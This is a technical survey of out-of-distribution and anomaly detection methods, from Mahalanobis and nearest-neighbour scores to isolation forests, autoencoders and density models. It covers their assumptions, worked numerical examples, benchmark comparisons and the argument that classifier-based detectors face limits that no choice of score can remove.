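*A Geometry-Based View of Mahalanobis OOD Detection* (Janiak, Binkowski and Kajdanowicz, 2025) compared the two distances on 22 image models, with ImageNet as the known data. The relative version had the lower average FPR95 on 15 of them, and the largest gains again came from models not fine-tuned on ImageNet. With one large vision transformer, it lowered FPR95 from 32.2% to 27.2% on NINCO but raised it from 20.5% to 29.9% on photographs of textures, which look much less like ImageNet objects.

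### Distance to the nearest neighbours

The mean of a class's features can be far from every training image in the class. If half of the images have a feature value near −5 and the other half near 5, the mean is 0, so an input at 0 has a Mahalanobis distance of zero even though none of the training images is near 0.

*Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Nearest Neighbors* (Sun, Ming and colleagues, 2022) uses the stored features of individual training images instead of means. The anomaly score is the ordinary distance from a new input's features to the k-th nearest stored features, with k set to 50 for CIFAR-10 and 1,000 for ImageNet. Using a later neighbour instead of the nearest keeps one odd training image from making an odd input look familiar. In the example above, the input at 0 would score about 5.

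The method does not assume Gaussian clouds, which matters because the features that Sun and colleagues examined failed a standard statistical test for them. But it still makes assumptions:

- Unknown inputs must lie farther from the training images than known ones do, so it fails where their features overlap.
- Distances must be comparable, and the method depends on scaling features to unit length. Without this step, FPR95 was 61 percentage points worse.
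- One threshold must suit every class. If a class has 100 training images and k is 1,000, at least 900 of the neighbours come from other classes, so even a typical member of the class may look distant.

Sun and colleagues also prove that the score can match an ideal detector, but the proof assumes that unknown inputs are equally likely to fall anywhere outside the dense regions of the training data. That assumption doesn't fit an input such as a wolf, whose features are much more likely to fall near those of the dogs in the training data.

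With an ordinary ImageNet classifier, nearest-neighbour distance had an average FPR95 of 54.7%, against 58.4% for energy and 87.4% for Mahalanobis distance. Energy did better on three of the four image collections, but nearest-neighbour distance did much better on the fourth, texture photographs (10.9% against 53.7%). Results improved with contrastive training, which pulls images of the same class together in feature space, to 38.5% for nearest-neighbour distance and 63.2% for a Mahalanobis method. Searching only a random 1% of the training images for neighbours gave 39.2%, so the method need not be slow.

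### ViM: adding the features back to the logits

A score based only on features can miss information in the logits. Wang and colleagues tested a network called BiT on textures and on iNaturalist, a collection of plant and animal photographs. A feature-only score called the residual had an AUROC of 0.977 on textures and 0.768 on iNaturalist, while the maximum logit had 0.817 and 0.868. They suggest that telling similar species apart requires information about individual classes, which the residual lacks.

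ViM, short for virtual-logit matching, combines the two sources:

1. Find the directions in which the training features vary most, typically 512 or 1,000 of them. Together these form the principal space.
2. Split a new input's features into a part inside this space and a part outside it. The length of the outside part is the residual.
3. Multiply the residual by a constant α, chosen so that the scaled residual and the largest logit have the same average over the training images.
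4. Add the result to the list of logits as a "virtual" class, apply softmax, and use the probability of the virtual class as the anomaly score.

The virtual class's probability ranks inputs in the same order as the sum of the scaled residual and the energy. Two images with the same logits of 7, 6 and 5 have the same energy of −7.41, so energy alone cannot separate them. If their scaled residuals are 5 and 9, the sums are −2.41 and 1.59, and the virtual class gets probabilities of 0.08 and 0.83.

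ViM assumes that familiar features lie close to a flat, lower-dimensional space and that unfamiliar ones lie farther from it. Wang and colleagues gave the residual and the logits equal importance because nobody knows in advance what the unknowns will be. On BiT, ViM reached an average AUROC of 0.909 over four collections, against 0.866 for Mahalanobis distance, the best existing method. It came third on iNaturalist, whose images had the smallest residuals.

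### How the scores compare

Müller and Hein tested these scores on 44 ImageNet models. The table gives FPR95, averaged over five collections of unfamiliar images, for all the models and for three that behave very differently.

| Score | All 44 models | SwinV2 | ViT | ResNet-50, contrastive training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax probability | 52.7% | 43.4% | 46.5% | 54.0% |
| Energy | 53.0% | 35.5% | 33.7% | 47.3% |
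| Mahalanobis | 42.5% | 41.6% | 25.7% | 95.5% |
| Relative Mahalanobis | 41.8% | 36.9% | 30.8% | 90.2% |
| Nearest neighbour | 48.9% | 40.0% | 54.3% | 47.0% |
| ViM | 41.9% | 35.7% | 26.9% | 72.0% |

On average, the feature scores do better than softmax and energy scores, but the choice of model can reverse the order. Nearest-neighbour distance does far better than Mahalanobis distance on the contrastive ResNet-50, the kind of network used for Sun and colleagues' main ImageNet result, but far worse on ViT.

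The choice of model does not explain every disagreement. Sun and colleagues also tested a vision transformer of the same design and size, and their Mahalanobis detector missed 70.5% of texture photographs, while Janiak and colleagues report 31.9% with such a model. The two papers may have used different versions of the model, so a ranking from one paper is weak evidence about another setup.

### Nearest neighbours in DINOv2

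Nearest-neighbour distance needs no class outputs, so it can work with models that learned without labels. DINOv2, a general-purpose vision model, learned this way from a very large collection of images. *Equipping Vision Foundation Model with Mixture of Experts for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, ICCV 2025) tested how well DINOv2's features reveal unfamiliar images.

One of the pilot tests used OpenImages, a broad collection of photographs. It used 1,000 randomly chosen classes as the known ones and another 1,000 as unknowns. A harder set of unknowns came from classes in the same broad categories as the known ones. The table gives the false positive rate at a 95% true positive rate (FPR95).

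| Score | Random unknown classes | Related unknown classes | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nearest neighbour | 8.2% | 17.2% | 12.7% |
| Maximum softmax probability | 31.4% | 54.3% | 42.9% |
| Maximum logit | 30.2% | 56.3% | 43.3% |
| Energy | 50.2% | 64.1% | 57.2% |

The gap is large, but the comparison depends on more than the scores. DINOv2 has no built-in classes, so the other three scores need an added classifier and depend on its quality. DINOv2's training data may also have included many of the "unknown" objects. If so, the test measures whether its features separate one list of classes from another, not whether they can be used to detect objects that are new to the model.

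With ImageNet as the known data and four other collections as unknowns, nearest neighbours had a smaller advantage, scoring 29.3% against 40.9% for maximum softmax probability and 52.0% for energy. Wang and colleagues found that many images in two of these collections, SUN and Places, are indistinguishable from ImageNet ones, which makes them doubtful tests. Fine-tuning DINOv2 on ImageNet made nearest-neighbour detection slightly worse on three of the four collections, but a large gain on textures still improved the average a little, to 28.3%.

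Janiak and colleagues tested DINOv2 at the same size and got a different ranking. Over their five collections, nearest-neighbour distance had an FPR95 of 40.2%, behind Mahalanobis distance (33.8%), maximum logit (32.8%) and ViM (28.9%). The two papers' results also differ on NINCO, which both used. Zhao and colleagues report an average of 8.9% for nearest neighbours over NINCO and one other collection, so their figure for NINCO alone can't exceed 17.8%, while Janiak and colleagues report 54.7%. Different settings, such as the number of neighbours, might explain the gap. Both papers suggest that DINOv2's features are useful for detection, but whether nearest neighbours are the best way to use them remains unclear.

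### Which feature geometries suit Mahalanobis distance

Across the 22 models that Janiak and colleagues studied, the FPR95 of plain Mahalanobis distance ranged from 25.3% to 56.5%. A model's ImageNet accuracy did not predict this rate well, so they examined whether the arrangement of the familiar features could explain it. Two measurements together tracked the results best.

One such score is local intrinsic dimensionality, the number of directions in which features spread out around a typical image. Doubling the search radius roughly doubles the number of neighbours if the features lie along a line, and roughly quadruples it if they lie on a flat sheet. Janiak and colleagues estimated this growth from the 50 nearest neighbours.

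It also matters how steeply the variance within classes falls from the direction in which members differ most to the one in which they differ least, because the squared Mahalanobis distance divides the squared deviation in each direction by the variance in that direction. Where the variance is 0.0001, a deviation of 0.1 adds 100 to the squared distance, as much as a deviation of 10 where the variance is 1.

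A lower product of the two measurements predicted better detection. A model whose features spread in many local directions therefore did best when variance fell more gently. No simple rule determined which directions to use, however. Ren and colleagues had found the useful signal in the directions of greatest variance, but one vision transformer in the newer study detected unknowns best using mainly the directions of least variance.

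Janiak and colleagues then tried to improve detection by dividing each feature vector by its length raised to a power β. A β of 0 leaves the features unchanged, and a β of 1 scales them to unit length. The best β varied widely between models and between sets of unfamiliar images. When they used the product to choose β for each model, without any unfamiliar images, FPR95 averaged 35.3% over 12 models, compared with 37.2% for unscaled features and 36.0% for unit-length features.

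That is a modest gain. The original finding was that models with a lower product tend to detect anomalies better, but within a single model the selection rule usually picks the β at which the product peaks. Janiak and colleagues acknowledge that the pattern between models need not hold within one. They also fitted a fuller formula to predict how much the scores of familiar images vary as β changes. Its predictions had a median rank correlation of only about 0.54 with the actual variation, where 1 would be perfect agreement. The product is a useful warning sign for a new model, but the detector still needs to be tested on that model.

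## Scores taken from density, reconstruction and isolation

A bank that checks card payments often has only a table of unlabelled past payments, nearly all of them normal, from which to judge whether a new payment fits. Nearest-neighbour distance can work here because it needs only stored examples. Other detectors that need no class labels measure how dense the data is around an input, how accurately a model can rebuild the input, or how quickly random cuts separate it from the rest of the data.

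### Local outlier factor

A single distance limit works badly when some parts of the data are denser than others. *LOF* (Breunig, Kriegel and colleagues, 2000) describes a loose cluster of 400 points, a tight cluster of 100, and a stray point just outside the tight one. If the points in the loose cluster are farther from their nearest neighbours than the stray is from the tight cluster, any limit low enough to flag the stray will also flag many points in the loose cluster.

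Their score, the local outlier factor, compares the density around a point with the density around its neighbours:

1. For each point o, find the distance to its k-th nearest neighbour, called its k-distance.
2. Define the reachability distance from p to o as the actual distance between them or o's k-distance, whichever is larger. This smooths out random differences among points that are very close to o.
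3. Average the reachability distances from p to its k nearest neighbours. The local density of p is 1 divided by this average.
4. Divide the average local density of the neighbours by the local density of p.

Suppose k is 2, a row of points lies at 0, 1, 2, 3 and so on, and a stray point lies at −5. The stray's nearest neighbours are at 0 and 1, so its average reachability distance is (5 + 6)/2 = 5.5. Each of those neighbours has an average of 1.5, so the stray scores 5.5/1.5 ≈ 3.67. In another row far away, the points are 10 apart. A point in the middle of that row is twice as far from its nearest neighbour as the stray is, but it scores 1 because its neighbours are equally spread out.

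Breunig and colleagues prove that points deep inside an even cluster always score close to 1. There is no general rule for how far above 1 an anomaly must score, and a score of 2 can be ordinary in data with strong local variation. If a point has at least k exact duplicates, its average reachability distance can be zero and its density infinite. This could easily happen with a rain gauge that reports zero on most days. To avoid this, Breunig and colleagues suggest counting only neighbours at different positions.

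### One-class methods

One-class methods learn a boundary around the normal data. Support vector data description fits the smallest sphere around the training points. It allows some points to fall outside, with a penalty, so that one bad reading doesn't inflate the sphere.

A plain sphere fits a crescent-shaped cluster badly because it includes the empty space inside the curve. The method therefore usually replaces ordinary distance with a kernel, a function that measures how similar two inputs are. A common choice is exp(−γ × squared distance), which is 1 for identical inputs and falls towards 0 as they move apart. A sphere in the space the kernel defines can correspond to a curved boundary, or several separate ones, in the original data.

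A one-class support vector machine works in the same space, but looks for a flat surface that separates most of the training points from the origin by the widest possible margin. With the kernel above, the two methods can produce the same boundary. The anomaly score is

score(x) = ρ − [a_1 k(x_1, x) + … + a_n k(x_n, x)],

where k is the kernel, x_1 to x_n are the training points, and training sets the weights a_i and the offset ρ. Most of the weights are usually zero. The remaining points, called support vectors, lie on or outside the boundary. An input that resembles none of them adds almost nothing to the sum, so its score is close to the maximum, ρ.

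The result depends on γ. With γ = 1, a support vector at a distance of 1 has a kernel value of 0.37, and one at a distance of 3 has a value of 0.0001. If γ is too large, the boundary shrinks to small islands around individual training points, and new normal inputs fall outside it. If γ is too small, the boundary encloses empty regions. The user must also choose how many training points may fall outside the boundary, which amounts to guessing the share of anomalies.

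### Isolation forest

Isolation forest doesn't compute densities or distances. It cuts the data at random and counts how many cuts it takes to leave a point on its own. Hîji, in *Anomaly Detection Isolation Forest*, gives the usual settings, which are 100 trees built from 256 points each:

1. Draw a random sample of the training data.
2. Pick a random feature and a random value between the smallest and largest in the sample, and split the points there.
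3. Split each part again in the same way until every point is alone or the tree reaches a depth limit.
4. Repeat with new samples to build the other trees.
5. Send a new input through every tree and average the number of cuts on its path. If a path stops at the depth limit with several points still together, add an estimate of the cuts still needed.

Anomalies are few and different from the rest, so they tend to have short paths. In one illustration that Hîji reproduces, an outlying point takes four cuts to isolate and an ordinary one takes 12.

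The score turns the average path length E[h(x)] into a number between 0 and 1:

s(x) = 2^(−E[h(x)]/c(n)), with c(n) = 2H(n − 1) − 2(n − 1)/n.

Here n is the number of points in each sample, c(n) is the expected path length for that sample size, and H(i) is approximately ln(i) + 0.5772. For 256 points, c(n) is 10.24. An input with a short average path of 4 scores 2^(−4/10.24) = 0.76, and one with an average path of 10.24 scores 2^(−1) = 0.5. If every input scores about 0.5, the data has no clear anomalies.

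Isolation forest is fast, but it can miss an isolated point in the middle of the data. Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Theoretical Investigation on Inductive Bias of Isolation Forest*, derived the exact expected path length for points on a line when the trees have no depth limit. Each gap between neighbouring points adds to a point's expected path length the width of the gap divided by the distance from that point to the far side of the gap.

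Among seven points at 0, 1, 2, 5, 8, 9 and 10, the point at 5 is the most isolated, with its nearest neighbours 3 away. Its expected path in an isolation forest is 0.2 + 0.25 + 1 + 1 + 0.25 + 0.2 = 2.90 cuts. The point at 0 has a neighbour only 1 away, but its expected path is 1 + 0.5 + 0.6 + 0.375 + 0.11 + 0.1 = 2.69 cuts, so the forest gives it a higher anomaly score than the point at 5. Its path is shorter because a point at the end needs a cut on only one side to isolate it, instead of both. Nearest-neighbour distance ranks these two points correctly, although Zheng and colleagues also found that it adapts less well when its settings do not suit the data.

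Hariri, Carrasco Kind and Brunner (2018), in *Extended Isolation Forest*, found another weakness of isolation forests. In two-feature data with one cluster around (0, 10) and another around (10, 0), the forest also gave low anomaly scores to the empty regions around (0, 0) and (10, 10), which they call "ghost" clusters. Each cut uses a single feature, so it runs straight across the whole region it divides. Cuts through the two real clusters cross in the empty corners, so an input there passes through many of them and looks normal. The researchers removed the ghosts by making cuts at random angles.

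### Reconstruction error

Another approach is to compress an input, rebuild it from the compressed version, and use the difference between the original and the rebuilt version as the anomaly score. A model that has learned the patterns in normal data should rebuild normal inputs well and unfamiliar ones badly.

Principal component analysis (PCA) reconstructs inputs using straight lines and flat surfaces. Like ViM, it finds the directions in which the training data varies most. The reconstruction error comes from the part of each input that lies outside those directions.

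Suppose two thermometers side by side normally agree, so PCA keeps only the direction in which both rise together. It rebuilds readings of 20 and 22 degrees as 21 and 21, with a mean squared error of 1. If both thermometers report 900 degrees, it rebuilds the readings with zero error. Bouman and Heskes (2025), in *Autoencoders for Anomaly Detection are Unreliable*, prove that some inputs like this have no reconstruction error however far we move from the training data.

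An autoencoder is a neural network that can do the same with curved patterns. Its encoder compresses the input to a short list of numbers, and its decoder rebuilds the input from them. Training reduces the error on normal examples but does not require the network to rebuild anomalies badly.

Bouman and Heskes describe two ways in which an autoencoder may reconstruct anomalies well. A network with ReLU units becomes linear far enough outside the data, as Hein and colleagues proved, so its reconstruction error can stay low along a line, as it does in PCA. An autoencoder may also interpolate between two groups of normal data and accurately reconstruct an input that lies between them.

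They tested this with an autoencoder trained on handwritten 4s, 5s and 7s, which compressed each image to just two numbers. They searched the possible pairs for regions with low reconstruction error, then decoded a pair from one that contained no training digits. The resulting image shared some features with the digits but did not resemble any of them. Its error was 0.014, while the lowest error for any normal digit was 8.47. With a network trained on 0s and 1s, a mixture of the two digits had an error of 0.022, while the lowest error for a normal digit was 1.61.

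Such a low compression limit rules out one common explanation, that the network learned to copy every input. But Bouman and Heskes had to search for these images, so the test does not measure how often natural anomalies escape detection. The problem also did not appear in every run. It depended on the choice of digits and the random starting point, and sometimes disappeared after one round of training and returned after the next. Bouman and Heskes recommend running such a search before relying on an autoencoder, since a user with no examples of anomalies cannot otherwise tell whether it has this fault. The conditions under which autoencoders are reliable are still poorly understood, according to *When Does Unsupervised Learning Succeed or Fail?* (2026).

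An autoencoder can also redraw a defect as the nearest normal pattern. The method is meant to work this way, since comparing a scratched part with its clean reconstruction should reveal the scratch. But a detector that averages the error over the whole image can miss it. In an image of 10,000 pixels, a scratch that changes 20 pixels by 0.5 adds 0.0005 to the mean squared error. A slight blur that changes every pixel by 0.05 adds 0.0025, so a clean part that the network happens to blur can score higher than a scratched one. Using the largest local error avoids this, but may cause false alarms at sharp edges that the network can't reproduce. If the system stores the rebuilt image in place of the original, the record no longer shows the scratch.

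### Density models and the likelihood paradox

Density models estimate how concentrated the normal data is around each input. The natural anomaly score is −log p(x), where p(x) is the density at input x, also called its likelihood. This score matches the formal definition of an anomaly that Ruff and colleagues use.

One kind of density model, a normalizing flow, uses a reversible function f to turn each input into a list of numbers that follow a standard normal distribution. It then computes

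log p(x) = log p_z(f(x)) + log |det ∂f/∂x|,

where p_z is the density of the normal distribution. The last term corrects for how much f stretches or squeezes the space around x.

Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018), in *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?*, trained Glow, a flow model, on CIFAR-10 and tested it on photographs of house numbers. They measured likelihood in bits per dimension, where a lower value means a higher likelihood. New CIFAR-10 images averaged 3.464 and house numbers 2.389, so the model assigned a far higher likelihood to the house numbers than to images like those it was trained on. Each image has 3,072 values, so the average difference is about 3,300 bits per image.

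The same reversal occurred with two other kinds of density model, and with a model trained on pictures of clothing and tested on handwritten digits. Averaging five separately trained flows did not help. Images of a single constant colour had the highest likelihood, at 0.589 bits per dimension. When the datasets were swapped, however, a flow trained on house numbers did not give CIFAR-10 images a higher likelihood than house numbers.

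Nalisnick and colleagues explain the result by saying that the house numbers "sit inside of" CIFAR-10. The house numbers' pixel values have roughly the same average as CIFAR-10's but vary less. If a one-dimensional Gaussian model of normal data has mean 0 and variance 1, its log density is a constant minus x²/2. The subtracted term averages 0.5 for normal inputs but only 0.125 for inputs with mean 0 and variance 0.25, which therefore have a higher average log density. For flows that stretch space equally everywhere, an approximate calculation predicts that the house numbers will get the higher likelihood whatever the model's parameters. Consistent with this explanation, greying the images reduced their variance and raised their likelihood.

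A better model would not necessarily fix the problem. Kim, Phee and Yoon (2026), in *Why Does Counterintuitive Likelihood Behavior Rarely Emerge in Tabular Anomaly Detection?*, build on an earlier result about the gap between the average log-likelihoods of normal and unfamiliar inputs. For a perfect model, the gap is

KL(Q‖P) + H(Q) − H(P),

where P is the distribution of the normal data and Q that of the unfamiliar data. KL(Q‖P) measures how much Q differs from P and is never negative, while the entropy H measures how varied each distribution is. If P is varied enough compared with Q, the gap is negative even though the model is perfect.

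### Typicality

The data may not lie where the density is highest. *WAIC, but Why?* (2018), which reported the same reversal with images of house numbers, notes that likelihoods do not show where most of the probability is concentrated.

A normal distribution with 1,000 independent dimensions, each with mean 0 and variance 1, has its highest density at the centre, where every coordinate is 0. The squared distance of a sample from the centre is the sum of 1,000 squared coordinates, each of which averages 1. The sum is therefore close to 1,000, and the distance is close to √1,000, or 31.6. Nearly all samples lie at a distance between 29 and 34.

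In a standard Gaussian distribution with 1,000 dimensions, the density at the centre is exp(500) times higher than at a distance of 31.6, but there is so little space near the centre that practically no samples fall there. If each coordinate is the brightness of a pixel, the centre is a plain grey image and the samples are images of random noise. The grey image has the highest density, but anyone who had seen only noise would find it very strange.

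The typicality test that Nalisnick and others proposed in 2019 therefore flags inputs with unusually high likelihood as well as those with unusually low likelihood. For a single input, the score is the absolute difference between −log p(x) and its average over the training data. The grey image now gets a very high anomaly score.

But the test uses only an input's likelihood, which very different inputs can share. A point with a first coordinate of 31.6 and 999 zeros passes because it has the usual density and is at the usual distance from the centre. Yet it is an obvious anomaly, since the first coordinate almost never goes beyond 4.

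### Likelihood ratios and the choice of coordinates

Likelihood ratios compare two models. In a version that Ren and co-workers introduced in 2019, one model learns the normal data and the other learns mainly its background. The anomaly score is

score(x) = log p_background(x) − log p_full(x).

This resembles the subtraction in relative Mahalanobis distance. In the Glow experiment, the average log-likelihoods are about −10,640 bits for a CIFAR-10 image and −7,340 bits for a house number. If a background model gave them −10,900 and −7,400 bits, the scores would be −260 and −60, and the house number's higher score would correctly mark it as more anomalous. Simple images have high likelihoods under both models, and the subtraction cancels that advantage. The entropy terms in the gap formula cancel for the same reason.

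Another group replaced the background model with a general-purpose image compressor such as PNG, since simple images produce small files. With either method, the result depends on the comparison chosen, and the detector can miss an input that is strange only in its background.

A deeper objection is that density depends on the coordinates used to describe the data. Suppose a factory makes square tiles with sides spread evenly between 1 and 3 centimetres. If we describe each tile by the length of its side, every tile has a density of 0.5. If we use its area instead, the density is 1/(4 × side), which is 0.25 for the smallest tiles and 0.083 for the largest. A detector that flags densities below 0.1 would flag no tiles using side length, but would flag every tile with a side above 2.5 centimetres using area, even though both measurements carry the same information.

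As Kim and colleagues recount, Le Lan and Dinh showed in 2021 that the choice of coordinates can make likelihood-based detection fail even with a perfect model. Typicality tests have the same problem because they use the same densities. Likelihood ratios avoid it because a change of coordinates multiplies both densities by the same factor, which cancels. A ratio instead depends on an explicit choice of background density, which still needs to be justified.

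### How the methods compare on tables and inspection images

These objections matter less for many tabular datasets than the image results suggest. Kim and colleagues tested flows and 13 other detectors on the 47 tabular datasets in ADBench, a widely used benchmark. They trained each detector on half of the normal rows and tested it on the remaining normal rows and all the anomalies. *Witnesses Explain Anomalies* (2026) used the same datasets but got a different ranking. The table gives the average AUROC.

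| Method | Kim and colleagues | *Witnesses Explain Anomalies* |
|---|---|---|
| Flow likelihood | 0.858 | – |
| Local outlier factor | 0.817 | 0.658 |
| Isolation forest | 0.801 | 0.762 |
| PCA | 0.772 | 0.741 |
| One-class support vector machine | 0.656 | 0.730 |

Local outlier factor comes second in one column and last in the other. *Witnesses Explain Anomalies* describes its detectors as unsupervised, which may mean that they learned from data containing anomalies. In that case, a group of similar anomalies could form a dense cluster, and local outlier factor could score them as normal. The papers also rescaled their data differently, which affects any method based on distances. Of the four methods that appear in both columns, PCA's score changes least. Isolation forest's changes slightly more, but it scores higher than PCA in both columns.

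The figures from Kim and colleagues are probably better than a user should expect. They chose each method's settings to maximise its average AUROC on these same 47 datasets, and a user without labelled anomalies can't do that.

The likelihood paradox was rare in these tests. The flow had an AUROC below 0.5 only on the yeast dataset, where it scored 0.465 and most of the other detectors also fell below 0.5. Kim and colleagues attribute the paradox's rarity to tables having fewer features than images, usually under 100, and weaker correlations between them. They tested the effect of size by reducing the number of dimensions in images. With CIFAR-100 as the normal data and house numbers as the unknowns, cutting 1,024 dimensions to 30 raised the AUROC from 0.084 to 0.349. That is still worse than guessing, so the number of dimensions explains only part of why the paradox is rarer in tables than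 in images.

The simple likelihood score also beat the typicality test on these tables, and a basic flow did better than a more elaborate one. More accurate density models may not help with images either, since tests in 2025 linked greater accuracy to worse detection.

Neither comparison includes a plain autoencoder. *Revisiting Energy-based Tabular Anomaly Detection* (2026) tested one on two datasets. On records from a bank's marketing campaign, the autoencoder had an AUROC of 0.731, ahead of local outlier factor (0.659), isolation forest (0.617) and a one-class support vector machine (0.607). On network attacks it reached 0.993, but the support vector machine (0.983) and isolation forest (0.964) also did well. Autoencoders can evidently be useful despite the failures that Bouman and Heskes found, although two datasets are too few to establish a general ranking.

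For industrial inspection, Kim and colleagues used MVTec AD, a collection of photographs of products with and without defects. The flow reached an AUROC of 0.910, against 0.754 for Deep SVDD, a neural-network version of the one-class sphere. Both detectors worked on features that another network had extracted from the photographs. These features are less correlated with one another than raw pixels are. The result supports using density scores on such features, but it is little evidence of how a flow trained directly on the photographs would perform.

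## Can a model trained only on known classes recognise an unknown one?

Density models and autoencoders learn what normal data looks like. A classifier is trained only to tell its own classes apart, yet many detectors for photographs compute their scores from a classifier. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, argue that this is a basic mistake that a better score cannot fix.

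### The argument step by step

1. Training rewards a classifier only for features that help to separate its known classes.
2. An unknown class may share the features that the network did learn. If a network separates trucks from cars by a pattern that dogs also happen to show, it may confidently label a dog "truck".
3. Scores based on logits measure doubt about which known label is right, not about whether the input belongs to a known class. A photograph of a cat beside a dog can therefore get a higher anomaly score than the dog labelled "truck".
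4. If a known and an unknown input produce the same features, every score computed from those features is the same for both. The logits come from the features, so they cannot separate the two inputs either. Some errors therefore remain whatever score the developer chooses.

Li and colleagues argue that a classifier of cars and trucks has no reason to learn how dogs differ from trucks. They do not claim that detection is hard in itself, since dogs look nothing like trucks.

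The first, third and fourth steps are hard to dispute. The second is only that features may coincide, so the strength of the argument depends on how often they do, which only experiments can show. The fourth step is also limited, because some detectors use an earlier layer of the network, where two inputs with the same final features may still differ.

### Tests of the features

Li and colleagues trained a ResNet-18, a small convolutional network, to classify CIFAR-10 images of airplanes, cats and trucks. It classified 95% of test images correctly. They then showed it images of dogs, whose features overlapped almost entirely with those of cats in a two-dimensional plot. Mahalanobis distance separated the dogs from the known classes with an AUROC of 0.537, barely better than guessing.

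Cats and dogs look alike, so this case favours the argument. But an even smaller network trained on cars and trucks labelled dogs as trucks with high confidence, nearly the same as for real trucks. Evidently, an unknown class doesn't have to look like a known one to people for a network to confuse the two, at least when the network has learned only two classes.

For a more realistic test, Li and colleagues used two convolutional networks and two vision transformers trained on ImageNet's thousand classes. The unknown images came from texture photographs, the plants and animals of iNaturalist, and ImageNet-OOD, which is drawn from ImageNet's larger parent dataset but excludes the thousand known classes. For each pairing of a model with a collection of unknowns, they trained an "oracle", a linear classifier that learns from labelled features of both known and unknown images. A real detector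 has no labelled unknowns, so they treat the oracle's AUROC on new images as a proxy for the best that any feature-based score could achieve. They call the AUROC's shortfall from 1 irreducible error. On the harder collections, even the oracle could not cleanly separate known from unknown images.

"Irreducible" is a little too strong, because a linear oracle can only use a flat boundary through the features, and a curved one might do better. The figure also applies to only one network and one set of unknowns at a time.

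In a second test, Li and colleagues found a larger source of error. They restricted Mahalanobis distance to the main directions of variation, and picked the number of directions (32, 64, 128 or 256) that worked best on the unknown images. This raised the AUROC by more than 10 percentage points on average. For the vision transformers, it closed nearly all of the gap between Mahalanobis distance and the oracle. The features mostly contained the information needed, but irrelevant features obscured it.

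A developer can't easily use this result, because the best directions depend on the unknowns. With one vision transformer, the 32 directions that most improved detection of ImageNet-OOD images worsened detection of textures and iNaturalist images. Relative Mahalanobis distance and ViM are designed to reduce the influence of irrelevant features using only known data. On the vision transformers, they did little better than plain Mahalanobis distance, and sometimes worse.

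### Doubt about the label and doubt about the source

Many ImageNet photographs show several objects, so more than one label can be right. Li and colleagues used human annotations to find these photographs and confirmed that classifiers are much less certain about them than about other known images. Scores based on logits separated these photographs from the unknown images in ImageNet-OOD with an AUROC of only about 0.6. The networks made the opposite error with photographs of striped textures. They were as confident about the stripes as about known images, and all the logit scores performed close to chance.

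In *One Model, Many Behaviors*, Krumpl, Avenhaus and Possegger (2026) provide independent evidence on the same point. They ran 21 detectors on 56 versions of ResNet-50, a widely used convolutional network, and separated the known images the network labelled correctly from those it got wrong. The table gives AUROC for three of the detectors. The GRAM detector uses statistics of the features in many layers, from early to late.

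| Score | Correctly labelled known images against unknowns | Mislabelled known images against unknowns | Correctly labelled against mislabelled known images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax probability | 0.907 | 0.677 | 0.848 |
| Nearest neighbour | 0.891 | 0.840 | 0.632 |
| GRAM | 0.897 | 0.897 | 0.500 |

Because maximum softmax probability is good at finding the classifier's own mistakes, it often confuses difficult known images with unknown ones, as the third step of the argument predicts. GRAM cannot detect the classifier's mistakes at all, but it separates unknown images equally well from the known images the classifier labels correctly and from those it labels incorrectly. The confusion therefore affects only some of the scores that a trained classifier can supply.

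Li and colleagues also measured how many unknowns the logit scores miss across 14 models and the same three collections. With the threshold set to accept 95% of known images, maximum softmax probability missed 66.5% of the unknowns on average, and the other logit scores missed more than 60%. The results varied widely between models, as these four show.

| Share of unknowns missed (FPR95) | ImageNet-OOD, softmax | ImageNet-OOD, maximum logit | Textures, softmax | Textures, maximum logit |
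|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 83.2% | 84.6% | 71.0% | 57.1% |
| ResNet-50 | 77.4% | 80.4% | 66.2% | 54.4% |
| ConvNeXt V2-L | 69.6% | 71.0% | 55.1% | 46.8% |
| DINOv2, largest version | 56.2% | 44.8% | 48.0% | 34.4% |

When both use maximum logit, the largest DINOv2 model misses roughly half as many unknowns as ResNet-18, but it is still a poor safeguard because it misses a third of texture photographs.

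The researchers also tested BART, a language model trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another. It was right 96.3% of the time on familiar text, but the logit scores failed to flag at least 95% of sentence pairs taken from image captions. However, those pairs use the same three labels as the training data, so accepting them was correct under the rule that only a new class makes an input OOD. On pairs adapted from a question-answering dataset, the scores missed between 83% and 88%.

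### Attempts to fix the problem

Outlier exposure trains the classifier to make low-confidence predictions on sample outliers, which encourages the network to learn features that the known classes don't require. Li and colleagues tested it on a CIFAR-10 classifier, using small photographs from 597 other classes as the outliers. It improved detection of most unknown classes, but not of handwritten digits, which look little like the outliers. It also reduced the classifier's accuracy by more than 10% on known classes whose appearance had changed, such as blurred cats.

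Another common proposal is to train several networks, called an ensemble, and treat an input as unfamiliar if they disagree about it. Disagreement is meant to capture epistemic uncertainty, the part of a model's uncertainty that comes from too little training data. Li and colleagues object that this uncertainty shrinks as known data accumulates, although the world contains as many unknown classes as before. They tested this by keeping the features of a ResNet-18 fixed and giving its last layer a range of plausible weights instead of a single set. As they added training images of airplanes, dogs and trucks, the range narrowed and detection got worse, approaching the level of an ordinary classifier.

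The test is a weaker argument against ensembles of whole networks. Enough data can determine the weights of one linear layer, but two whole networks can classify every known image the same way and still classify a wolf differently. Whether they do depends on how differently they learned, so an ensemble isn't guaranteed to flag the wolf as unknown either.

Li and colleagues call adding an "anything else" class to the classifier the most natural remedy. They trained a ResNet-18 to recognise keyboards and porcupines, and used cups and skyscrapers as examples of everything else. The model correctly placed bottles and cans, which resemble cups, in the new class, but did badly on hamsters and mice, which are closer to porcupines. The remedy therefore works when a developer can collect examples that represent the unknowns the model will encounter. Li and colleagues doubt that this is possible in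 self-driving, where each surprise may be different.

Combining feature and logit scores helped on textures with several models but did not clearly help on iNaturalist or ImageNet-OOD. If two inputs have the same features, neither part of the combined score can distinguish them.

Larger models trained on more data learn more of the useful features, but the improvement with scale is slow. Li and colleagues compared 12 models, up to the largest version of DINOv2. On ImageNet-OOD, this model still had more than 5% irreducible error, meaning the oracle's AUROC stayed below 0.95. The best of six real scores remained well below the oracle. Much of that gap closed when the researchers used the unknown images to choose the features, so even at this scale the larger difficulty was knowing which features to use.

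Density models avoid the first step of the argument because they learn the distribution of the known data instead of the boundaries between classes. The objection to them is that judging whether an input is unknown requires comparing its probability among unknown inputs with its probability among known ones, and a density model gives only the second.

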